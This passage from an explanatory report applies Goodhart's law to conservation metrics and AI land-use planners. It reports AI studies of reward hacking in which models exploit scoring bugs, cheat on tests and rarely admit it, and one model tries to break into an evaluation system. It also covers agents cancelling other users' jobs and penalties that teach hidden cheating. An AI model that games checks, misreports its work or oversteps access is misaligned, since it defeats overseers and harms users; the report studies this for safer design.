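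Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyse a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go with the lowest values of the goal. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum. Oddly, it falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. Doubling the cut-off score divides the expected value by four for one tail exponent and by eight for a lighter tail. The earlier paper already gave a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal.

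REDD+ may have heavy-tailed errors, since a few of the 44 evaluated projects account for most of the excess credits. But 44 projects are too few to show the shape of the error distribution's tail, and a very large project will have a large error in hectares even if its percentage error is ordinary. Majka and El-Mhamdi say researchers still need to find out how common heavy tails are in real metrics.

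Comparing more options therefore reliably increases disappointment, but whether it also does damage depends on errors that few managers have measured. In simulations by Langford and colleagues, Zonation optimized intensively using faulty maps and still produced the best plan. Better prediction helps in every case here because it reduces the error.

### When the score rises and the goal falls

AI researchers have run experiments in which they could observe a proxy diverge from a goal. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people, so the researchers always knew the "true" score. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices and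 served as proxies. The researchers then optimized answers against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating up to 60,000 answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For the method of keeping the best of many answers, this formula fitted well:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the proxy goes wrong. The true score peaks when d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β would move the peak to d = 5, or the best of about 200 billion answers, if the formula held that far.

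These coefficients are invented, but they show that comparing more answers can be a fairly weak form of pressure, because d grows slowly with the number of answers. A moderately better proxy then allows a search over vastly more answers. Reinforcement learning moves much further from ordinary answers because each training step builds on the last.

The researchers classified their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories and attributed the fall in the true score mainly to extremal failure, because the optimized answers were unlike those the proxies had learned from. Regressional failure with normally distributed errors could not explain the fall, because the true score would then have kept rising.

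Larger reward models and more training data reduced the fall, but larger models are not always more robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of exploit.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. They kept each reward fixed and strengthened the optimizer, mainly by increasing the size of the neural network that made the decisions, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of those, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

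In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but the stopped car never finished its journey. Pan and colleagues don't use the four categories, but this looks like a causal failure, because stopping the car raises the average speed in a way that doesn't shorten journeys.

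Another flawed reward counted speed only near the junction. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. Forest projects have a similar problem when they shift clearing onto neighboring land.

More precise control and better information did not improve the true reward either. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic program adjust acceleration more finely, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When they gave the epidemic program more test results, the true reward fell slightly, because the flawed reward left out the political damage from restrictions. Sharper satellite images could likewise make a land-use planner better at pursuing a reward that leaves out the people living on the land.

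Stronger optimizers sometimes did better on the true measure too. In one version of Riverraid, the reward was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true measure was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, which helped the plane stay alive and also took it past more checkpoints, earning more points. But some programs found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start, where it was safe and had no need to shoot.

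In most cases, the flawed and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, even when optimization did harm. A manager therefore can't conclude from a strong correlation that a metric is safe to maximise.

The two experiments found different effects of size. In the reward-model experiment, a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. The researchers compared only two sizes, so they could have missed a trend. Another possible reason is that the larger language model started with better answers and had less to gain from the proxy, whereas the traffic programs had to learn everything from the reward.

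### What current models do

The planners discussed so far make one kind of decision, but general-purpose AI models can write code, search the internet and use other programs. Evaluators test these models for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they could identify this as behavior users didn't want, so a better understanding of the task would not have stopped them.

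Reward hacking has not consistently increased with ability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, but that more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that how a company trains a model matters a great deal. It warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because a more capable model may find methods that are more damaging or harder to detect.

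Other tests also show large differences between models:

| Test | Lowest rate of reward hacking | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) among the models reported here |

The first row comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). The second comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports both figures in that row. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% on the Gray Swan test. The two tests' results aren't comparable because the tasks and the opportunities to cheat differ.

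Some evidence suggests that heavy reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3 cheated in only 0.6% of cases on the same benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, calls this comparison suggestive but does not infer any general effect of scale. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about its grader as reinforcement learning went on.

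Harder programming tasks also tended to lead more of the eight models to cheat in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). Many conservation tasks are nearly impossible, such as meeting every species' target on a tiny budget. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's rate of hacking in one type of game did not predict its behaviour in others, so a model that behaves well in coding tests could still exploit a land-use simulator.

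A flaw can also spread without anything that most people would call cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on the resulting text, and several models began mentioning creatures excessively. People noticed because goblins are conspicuous, but a reserve planner's bias towards one type of soil might go unnoticed because its maps could look normal.

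### Would a better understanding of nature help?

A stronger planner might avoid many of these failures because it would understand ecosystems better. Suppose its goal is old woodland and it treats owl nests only as evidence of that. The more it knows about owls, the less weight it will give to nests in boxes. Likewise, it would stop relying on carbon as evidence in the Amazon's intact forests and look for something better. Better causal knowledge reduces both extremal and causal failures for a planner that treats its metrics as evidence of its goal.

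If the reward is the number of nests, a planner with the same knowledge would buy nest boxes. The argument for stronger planners holds for those that treat the metric as evidence about the goal, but reinforcement learning on a metric rewards planners for maximising the metric itself.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes the same distinction about safety rules. A rule is evidence of what a system's designers want, but a system trained to maximise reward may treat it as an obstacle. Suppose a planner gains 10 points each time it breaks a rule, and a monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 50 points. Breaking the rule earns 5 points on average, so training will tend to encourage it.

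The low rates of cheating in some recent models are the best evidence that developers can train models to respect the purpose of a task. However, tests for cheating work because researchers can recognise a cheat, usually within hours. An AI planner's mistake about a forest might take decades to show, so developers would have much less feedback for correcting it.

An optimizer with wider power to act can also change the conditions in which people tested its metric. *On Goodhart's law* simulates a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards whatever the program has shown. The metric underestimates this shift, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction is still 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the program, the best one gives the user 56,539 points of satisfaction, but the one that scores highest on the metric gives only 986.

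The researchers chose these settings to make a point and don't treat the example as proof that real systems behave this way. But land-use planners could change people's behaviour in a similar way. If a planner reserves all the forest near a village for wildlife, residents may start cutting wood in areas the planner's model treats as undisturbed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) note in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that such feedback matters more as a system gains power to change its surroundings.

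Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict how much optimization a metric will withstand before it fails. In ecology, this is sometimes too pessimistic. Ferreira and colleagues found the level at which carbon stopped indicating species richness by surveying existing carbon-rich forests. They could not have surveyed a landscape that no one had created yet, such as Yao's square of shoreline with all its rangeland built over.

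### Landowners who use AI

Gaming a conservation metric takes skilled work. A developer has to read the rules, compare methods and find land for which the rules are generous. AI could make this work much cheaper without misbehaving, because it would be doing exactly what its client asked.

The earlier example of a REDD+ developer shows how much the number of options could matter. With four forecasts, each right on average, using the highest gave the project three times the credits it deserved. Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 combinations of reference areas, models and settings. If their errors are independent and equally large, the highest forecast averages about 1.15% a year instead of 0.7%, and the project gets 7.5 times the credits it deserves. Real forecasts would share many of their errors, so the effect would be smaller, but trying another combination would take almost no effort.

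Better prediction would help sellers even under the newer REDD+ rules, because those who foresee a fall in deforestation before the regulator does can join in time to earn credits for it.

The evidence that AI systems find loopholes in scoring rules comes from software tests, not from land markets. Software gives instant feedback on whether a trick has worked, whereas a seller of credits may wait years for an auditor's decision. But England's biodiversity score and its exemptions are public, and a program could calculate the score for thousands of site boundaries and habitat plans in minutes. Regulators can run the same search before they publish a rule and close any loopholes they find. They will probably still be at a disadvantage, because a seller needs only one loophole that they missed.

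The use of loopholes can also spread from one AI system to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

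Publishing project documents is one of the best defences against fraud in conservation markets, but other sellers' agents could use the same documents to learn how to copy a successful trick. Outside scrutiny is probably still worth this risk, but only if regulators can change a rule soon after someone has exploited it.

### Planners that affect their own monitoring

A planner could also become the second party. Suppose an agency rewards a planner for the number of lynx that cameras record and lets it decide where the cameras go. Moving the cameras from random spots to well-used trails could double the count without adding any lynx. Even with no intent to deceive, a planner that learns only from the count will learn to move cameras as readily as it learns to protect forest.

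*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect adversarial failures in its experiment, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. It warned that this could change and that its formulas might then stop working. Models have since attempted this kind of manipulation. In one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt failed because AISI had secured the system.

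Punishing a model for the cheating that a monitor detects may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't see, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. This worked in their experiments, but only with small models and simple monitors.

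Asking the system what it did is not a reliable check either. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

None of these cases involved an ecosystem. CAPTAIN and the Malawi planner only propose maps, so neither can influence a sensor. The danger would come if an agency gave one system control over both management and monitoring, which might look efficient because the same drones could do both jobs. Keeping management and monitoring separate would remove the easiest route to this failure.

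### Many agents and one resource

Rivers, pastures and fisheries usually have many users, each of whom could have their own AI agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that draw water from the same reservoir. Each takes what its own task requires, and together they can empty it. An agent that holds back leaves more for the others, so the paper argues that someone has to enforce limits on all of them. This is a version of the problem of the commons, and the paper offers reasoning rather than an experiment.

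Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran experiments, though with computing budgets and calendars instead of water. In one of their four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of computing jobs, and all the jobs drew on one overnight budget that was too small for them. In one scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million units of text from an AI model but shared a budget of 100 million. The experiment compared these agents, which could message one another, with a single coordinator that handled everybody's jobs.

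| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents that could communicate | Separate agents that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

*Value of the completed jobs, as a share of the best possible result.*

The more capable model, Opus 5, did better in every arrangement, but its team still achieved less than half of what its coordinator did. Each agent on the team had instructions to serve its own user, and none was responsible for the total value of the work. This counts as an adversarial failure in Manheim's broad sense, even though no agent needed bad intentions to cause it.

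The results don't fit the simple picture of agents draining a reservoir, because the agents did not all take as much as they could. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Much of the budget also went to jobs that the agents never finished. The title of another experiment, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, describes a similar failing.

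Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a measure of overall efficiency would have favoured it. A water authority that judged its agents by total crop value could likewise reward those that cut off the smallest farms.

The best remedy in this setting was adding a leader agent with no jobs of its own. When Paliskara and colleagues told this leader to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator, but the largest teams did not. A river authority could play a similar role if the users accepted it. Paliskara and colleagues caution that systems that arise on their own may have no leader.

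It is unclear how far these results apply to living resources, because fish left uncaught can breed, while a computing budget left unused overnight is wasted. Agents that did nothing were a large part of the failure in these experiments, but they might be the most useful agents in an overfished sea.

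## Whether several metrics at once would help

Many of the failures described so far involve something the metric left out. A measure of forest carbon omits birds, for example, and a count of protected hectares omits rangers. Measuring the missing thing too is an obvious remedy, but it requires a further decision that can matter as much as the choice of metrics. A planning program has to rank its options, so somebody must decide how far a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another.

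### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose an agency can pay for only one of two projects. A plantation scores 100 for carbon and 20 for birds, while a native forest scores 60 for carbon and 55 for birds.

| Rule | Plantation | Native forest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on each | 60 | 57.5 | Plantation |
| Most carbon, with a floor of 40 for birds | Fails | 60 | Native forest |
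| Geometric mean (square root of carbon × birds) | 44.7 | 57.4 | Native forest |
| Set of trade-offs | Stays in | Stays in | People decide |

The weighted sum gives a fragile answer here, because the native forest wins if the weight on carbon falls below 47%. The answer also depends on the units. If the agency scored birds out of 200 instead of 100, the forest would win with equal weights. The geometric mean's ranking doesn't depend on the units, since doubling every bird score raises both projects' means in the same proportion. However, a single score of zero makes a project's whole mean zero.

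A weighted sum can also rule out compromises. Suppose the alternatives to the plantation are a reedbed that scores 20 for carbon and 100 for birds, and a mixed woodland that scores 55 for both. Whatever the weights, either the plantation or the reedbed has a weighted sum of at least 60, so the woodland is never chosen. It would be chosen if the sites were ranked by geometric mean, or if each score had to be at least 40.

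A floor is easy to explain and guarantees a minimum, but a floor of 40 treats 39 and 41 as completely different and 41 and 90 as the same. Like the old target of protecting 17% of land, it gives nobody a reason to go further.

The set of trade-offs excludes a plan only if another plan scores higher on at least one metric and no lower on the rest. A project scoring 50 for carbon and 50 for birds would drop out because the native forest scores higher on both. People then choose among the remaining plans, which economists call Pareto-efficient, and can see what each choice gives up. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) recommends comparing AI models this way and making any combined score explicit, but warns that using many metrics can be costly. The set also grows quickly as metrics are added. If 100 plans have independent random scores, about 5 remain with two metrics and about 44 with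 five, so people may need another rule to choose among them.

Markets can't use a set of trade-offs, because buyers and sellers need a single unit. In *Reversing biodiversity loss requires a World Biodiversity Organisation*, Pearse, Allen and colleagues describe a long-standing conflict between ecologists, who offer a suite of metrics, and financial firms, which want one. They warn that a single unit makes different ecosystems interchangeable on paper, so traders can profit while the ecological losses stay where they happened.

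The plantation's lead on carbon in this example is not typical. *The biodiversity and ecosystem service contributions and trade-offs of forest restoration approaches*, which combines 264 studies from 53 countries, found that native forests stored more carbon above ground and supported more biodiversity. Plantations were better only at producing wood, so a real agency would face this dilemma more often over timber than over carbon.

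### What happens to whatever is left out

An agency will probably leave out something people care about, however many metrics it uses. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this does serious harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. All the attributes draw on the same limited resource, such as land or money. An optimizer raises a score as far as it can, but the score depends on only some of the attributes.

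If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the metrics will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the score.

Suppose a manager wants the highest total of carbon, birds and clean water, but tells a program to maximise only carbon plus birds. The squares of the three scores can't add up to more than 867, so each extra point on a score uses up more of that limit than the last.

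| Stage | Carbon | Birds | Water | Carbon + birds | Total of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 11 | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Partway | 17 | 17 | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| End | 20.8 | 20.8 | 0 | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The program helps at first, because water is plentiful and the other two are scarce. By the end, the manager is worse off than at the start, although the program's score has risen throughout.

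The loss in this example is limited because water can't fall below zero, but the main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. For any level of overall value, however low, full optimization will leave the person below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete score if, and only if, the achievable states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a state pushed too far in any direction must become impossible or undesirable. One way to meet this condition is for each attribute to contribute separately to value and to resource use, with each further unit adding less value for the resources it uses.

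The assumption that sacrificing an omitted attribute frees resources fits money and land well, since a hectare of plantation can't also be a bog. It fits less well inside a single forest, where removing the dung beetles would not let the trees store more carbon. A planner that didn't count beetles might neglect them, but it would gain nothing by removing them. Current planners also stop long before the theorem's end point, because they are allowed to restore or protect only a set amount of land.

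Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the optimizer keep every attribute the metric omits unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but the optimizer would have to avoid affecting many things, some of them unknown.

The other remedy is to change the score regularly so that it contains the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, the manager would stop the program when all three scores reached 17. This works only if the program wastes nothing, meaning it lowers water only when that raises carbon or birds. Without that assumption, switching the program off immediately is safest. People must also be able to react before the program has changed the forest much, which is hard when old trees can stand for decades after their seedlings have stopped surviving.

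In the model, combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the score needs to include only the attribute most worth improving and the one least worth keeping, while everything else stays fixed. Repeatedly revising a short list of metrics can therefore work better than using a long, fixed list.

### Planning for carbon and wildlife together

In simulations, adding a missing metric often reduces performance on the original one only slightly. Silvestro and colleagues trained five versions of CAPTAIN to plan restoration, always with half of the weight on cost. Across the versions, the other half shifted from all carbon to all biodiversity. They tested each version on 100 simulated landscapes with 500 species. Even a low or moderate weight on biodiversity led CAPTAIN to choose areas that did disproportionately more for threatened species, while the carbon captured fell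 only slightly.

This makes sense if many plans are almost equally good for carbon. Suppose 40 sites would each store between 98 and 100 units. Choosing among them based on threatened species would lose at most 2% of the carbon but could make a large difference to the species. An earlier global study of restoration took the same approach. According to IIASA's *Pinpointing high impact areas for ecosystem restoration*, the study's joint plan would deliver 91% of the potential benefit for biodiversity and 82% of the climate benefit, and reduce costs by 27%.

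In *Navigating Spatial Trade-offs in Restoration Planning*, Moreno-Faguett, Castillo-Mandujano and colleagues divided continental Chile into 812,910 squares and planned restoration for extinction risk, carbon and water. They used goal programming, which first finds the best possible result for each objective alone, then looks for the plan that falls least short of those results overall.

They then added the chance that restoration would last, estimated from wildfires, human pressure and invasive species. This replaced about 16.6% of the chosen squares and raised the plan's score for lasting success by 11.1 percentage points. The carbon score fell by 4.1 points and the water score by 2.4. The real losses may be even smaller, because the score of a plan that ignores wildfires includes carbon that may later burn.

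A 2026 study led by Camilo Alejo, *Maximizing Nature-based Solutions using Artificial Intelligence*, used an AI planner to find land for Canada's 30% conservation and restoration targets. The best of its three conservation scenarios combined threatened species with "irrecoverable" carbon, which could not be recovered by 2050 if released. This scenario also improved ecological integrity and surface-water stability compared with Canada's existing protected areas, according to Sustainability in the Digital Age's *AI-driven study maps Canada’s best opportunities for conservation and restoration* (2026).

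A plan built around two priorities also served others, which is encouraging. But the existing protected areas cover only 14% of the country, so some of the improvement may come simply from protecting more land. The planner also left out climate projections and did not fully account for the cost of converting land or for local economic trade-offs. Any of these omissions could have changed the plan, as an omission did in Chile.

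Credits can create a weighted sum even if nobody designs one. A landowner who sells both carbon and biodiversity credits will want the highest total income, so the prices act as weights. If the two projects in the first example cost the same, the native forest earns more only when a bird point sells for over 1.14 times the price of a carbon point. Silvestro and colleagues propose calculating how much a biodiversity credit would have to sell for to make a plan that gives biodiversity more weight as profitable as the carbon plan. That price would differ from region to region, so a single global price would favour carbon in some places and wildlife in others.

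### Safeguards for Dutch dairy farms

The Dutch dairy industry wanted to track its effect on nature with one main number. Bull, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Towards positive net outcomes for biodiversity*, built an index from the records of 8,950 farms. The index converts seven indicators, such as greenhouse gas emissions and the area of herb-rich grassland, into estimates of the share of the world's species that could disappear, then adds up those estimates.

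Converting land abroad to grow feed caused the most damage. Surplus nitrogen and ammonia contributed little to the index, although they are important causes of biodiversity loss within the Netherlands. A company that optimized the index could therefore concentrate on feed and ignore nitrogen. Bull and colleagues warn that excellent results on six indicators could hide an unacceptable result on the seventh.

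The proposed safeguards include a minimum or maximum for each indicator. For example, at least 65% of the protein that cows eat should come from the farm or its surroundings, and the industry should emit less than 44,000 tonnes of ammonia. Meeting all the preventive safeguards would reduce the damage shown by the index by about 94%. This is a good result for such limits, since most of them came from existing policies and research rather than an attempt to improve the index.

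Setting the limits still takes judgement. The maximum for surplus nitrogen is 105,000 tonnes under the human health standard, but 8,700 to 35,000 tonnes under ecological standards. Reducing the damage may also mean producing less milk. Bull and colleagues estimate that bringing the worse half of farms up to the current median would cut the damage by 48% and milk production by about 26%. If shoppers then bought milk from other countries, some of the damage would probably move there.

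One safeguard requires all soy and palm products in feed to be certified as responsibly produced, and the index assumes that certified soy causes no deforestation. But the industry buys its soy certificates through a "book and claim" system, in which its cows need not eat the certified beans. The payments may help responsible growers, but a company can meet the safeguard without changing its own supply. This makes a causal failure possible, and adding more indicators would not change that.

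The index also omits pesticides, water use and phosphorus because data on them were not available. A farm that grew more of its own feed to meet the protein safeguard might use more of all three, which is the kind of tradeoff Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

### Language models with two targets

An AI system may also fail to balance several metrics even when instructed to. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple 100-step simulations. In one, the model had to keep a level close to a target, and too much was as bad as too little. Heath plants similarly need some grazing but not too much.

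Both models mostly succeeded at controlling one level, but with two independent levels, they often pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini overshot a target of 100 by almost 11,000.

In another simulation, the model divided ten units per step between two stocks, and the reward for adding to a stock shrank as that stock grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced the two at first, then gave everything to one from the eleventh step onwards, finishing with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results but did not prevent all the failures.

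Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, or that their training may have added rewards together in a way that favours extremes. They propose training with rewards that have diminishing returns, which would encourage balance much as a geometric mean does. But they did not test these explanations, and they published examples of failures rather than failure rates. Both models are small and old by current standards. The most useful lesson for planners is probably that short trials can miss failures, since these often appeared after many steps of sensible behaviour.

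### Which failures extra metrics prevent

Extra metrics work best against regressional failure, as long as they measure the same goal and their errors are independent. In the earlier example of 100 sites, surveying each site four times cut the error from 10 points to 5. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5 instead, the average of the four surveys would have an error of 7.9 points, and more surveys could never bring it below 7.1. With four surveys, the chosen site would be 20 points better than average if the errors were correlated and 22 if they were independent, compared with 18 for a single survey.

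Metrics that come from the same map or model share its errors. CAPTAIN's carbon score adds up the carbon in every simulated plant, and its biodiversity score counts the same plants. If the simulator overestimates how fast trees return to restored land, both scores can be too high, and their agreement is not evidence that either is accurate. At Lake Malawi, the spatial terms in the reward likewise did not correct the land values.

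Extra metrics help against extremal failure if each stops working under different conditions from the others. In the Amazon's intact forests, carbon is a poor indicator of species, but a direct count of birds still works. Two metrics that researchers had tested only in damaged forests might both fail in intact ones.

A second metric can also expose a causal failure. A forester who counted hollow trees as well as owl nests would notice that nest boxes had raised the nest count without adding hollow trees. An optimizer rewarded on both counts might still put up boxes, depending on how the reward combined them. Under a weighted sum, a large enough increase in one score can make up for any shortfall in the other. Under a geometric mean, raising one score tenfold raises the reward about threefold. If only the lower score counts, inflating the higher one achieves nothing, but the optimizer has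 a reason to inflate the lower one.

Using several metrics also makes gaming harder for sellers of credits, because they have to falsify more figures and keep them consistent with one another. This works only if the rules fix the list of metrics in advance. A seller who can report the best three results out of ten will tend to pick those with the largest errors in the seller's favor, so a longer list to choose from makes the problem worse.

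### Keeping some measurements for audit

An agency can also keep some measurements out of the objective and use them only to check the result. AI researchers often do this. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents try to improve language models in several subjects at once. After each round, an agent sees each subject's score and a list of the models that no other model beats in every subject. It never sees the results of a second group of tests, which show whether the improvement is general.

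The Dutch index shows why outside figures are useful. For 2020, the farm data implied about three times as much herb-rich grassland as the national statistics listed as natural grassland. The index alone would not have revealed this gap. Different definitions may explain part of it, and the two sources agreed well on the change since the previous year.

One drawback of an audit is that its surveys don't help to choose the plan. Suppose an agency can afford five surveys at each of 100 sites, and each survey has an independent error of 10 points. If the agency uses all five to choose, the top-scoring site will be 22.9 points better than average. If it uses four and keeps one for the audit, the chosen site will be 22.4 points better, a loss of half a point. The agency could save money by doing the fifth survey only at the site it chooses.

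The chosen site's score will be almost 6 points too high on average. One audit survey is too noisy to show this at a single site, but if 50 districts each chose a site this way, their average audit result would have an error of only about 1.5 points. Audits are therefore more useful for judging a whole programme than a single project.

Leaving a goal out of the objective can also put it at risk. If an agency cares about beetles but measures them only to audit the plan, its planner may sacrifice them, as the theorem predicts for any omitted attribute that competes for resources. The agency can reduce this risk by auditing with a separate measurement of a goal that is already in the objective. For example, it could reward the planner for bird numbers predicted from satellite images and audit the plan with bird counts on the ground.

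An audit also loses value each time people use it to decide which plans to accept. Suppose a bad plan has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can submit 20 versions, each with an independent chance, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The agency would have to limit attempts. It should also keep the audit sites secret until the survey is over, or managers could look after those places and neglect the rest. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the agency's work, so it should publish the locations and results afterwards and choose new sites for the next audit.

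## Whether objectives that account for uncertainty would help

An audit shows an agency how far off its scores tend to be, but only after it has chosen a plan. If the agency already knows which scores are unreliable, it can tell the planner to give them less weight from the start. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in what the agency has to know about its own errors.

### Shrinking noisy scores

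Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average, and pulls harder on noisier scores. It uses the formula for expected quality from the pond example, but gives each site its own error:

adjusted score = average + [variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of the site's error)] × (score − average)

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points across sites. Site A scores 30 points above average with a standard error of 10, so shrinkage multiplies its score by 100 ÷ 200, giving 15. Site B scores 25 points above average with a standard error of 5, so its score is multiplied by 100 ÷ 125, giving 20, and B now ranks above A. If both sites had the same error, shrinkage would correct the manager's expectations but not change the ranking.

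The correction is only as accurate as the manager's estimates of the errors. If B's surveyor was careless and the real error was 15, B's score should have shrunk to about 8, and A was the better choice. Shrinkage also can't correct a mistake that raises every score equally, because the average rises too.

Knowing how the error is distributed can help a lot. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 and an instrument that always reads exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. If the quantity averages zero, a reading of 10.5 almost certainly means 0.5. The formula above, which assumes a normal error of the same size, would give 0.1. But a Bayesian estimate can be trusted only if the truth is among the possibilities it covers.

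### Scoring by a lower bound

A more cautious planner ranks sites by how bad they might plausibly be:

lower bound = estimate − α × standard error

The manager chooses α, which sets the degree of caution. Sites A and B tie at 20 when α is 1, but B scores higher, 15 to 10, when α is 2.

Atte Moilanen and colleagues brought this idea to reserve planning in *Planning for robust reserve networks using uncertainty analysis*. In their worked example, an agency picks three of 15 sites to protect three species, and wants the worst-covered species to occupy as many of the chosen sites as possible. Going by the best estimates, the best choice is sites 2, 10 and 12, where each species is expected to occupy at least 1.3 sites. If every estimate might be half a standard error too high, the best choice is sites 1, 11 and 12, which still guarantee an expected 1.05 sites per species.

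In another of their examples, such a discount allows for errors in each site's probability but not for the mistake of treating the sites as independent. A species has a 90%, 95% and 85% chance of living at three sites, so the chance that it lives at one or more of them is 99.9% if the sites are independent. Lowering each figure by one standard error only reduces this to 98.75%. But if the sites are so close together that the species lives at all of them or none, the chance falls to 80%.

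Lower bounds also penalize poorly surveyed places, some of which may be excellent. Moilanen and colleagues therefore separately calculate how easily a plan could turn out much better than expected.

Kujala, Moilanen and colleagues (2013), in *Conservation Planning with Uncertain Climate Change Projections*, applied the discount to 42 amphibian and 64 reptile species in Europe. They predicted where each would live in 2080 using four types of statistical model, then adjusted the map cell by cell:

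discounted probability = mean of the four models − α × their standard deviation

With α at 1, a cell's value is its mean minus its standard deviation, so a cell with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 is worth 0.3, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is worth 0.4. Any negative result counts as zero.

The study treated emissions scenarios separately and tested what would happen if planners prepared for the wrong one. A plan made for one scenario lost only 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points of average coverage when another came true. Some species were much more sensitive. The plan for one scenario protected almost 56% of the Iberian rock lizard's future range, while the plan for another protected only 27%.

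### When the models share a mistake

All four types of model used the same species records and the same climate model, so an error in either could make them agree on a wrong answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement can't reveal an error that every evaluator shares. If four models all give a forest 70 points, it may be worth 70, or it may be worth 40 and all four may share a 30-point error. The scores are the same in both cases, so only an outside measurement can distinguish the two.

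Afrin and Shihab also tested several ways of combining the scores of five AI judges on 120 maths problems. Penalising answers on which the judges disagreed led to 13 correct choices, compared with 12 for a plain average. The model writing the answers rarely produced a correct one, so the test could have missed a benefit.

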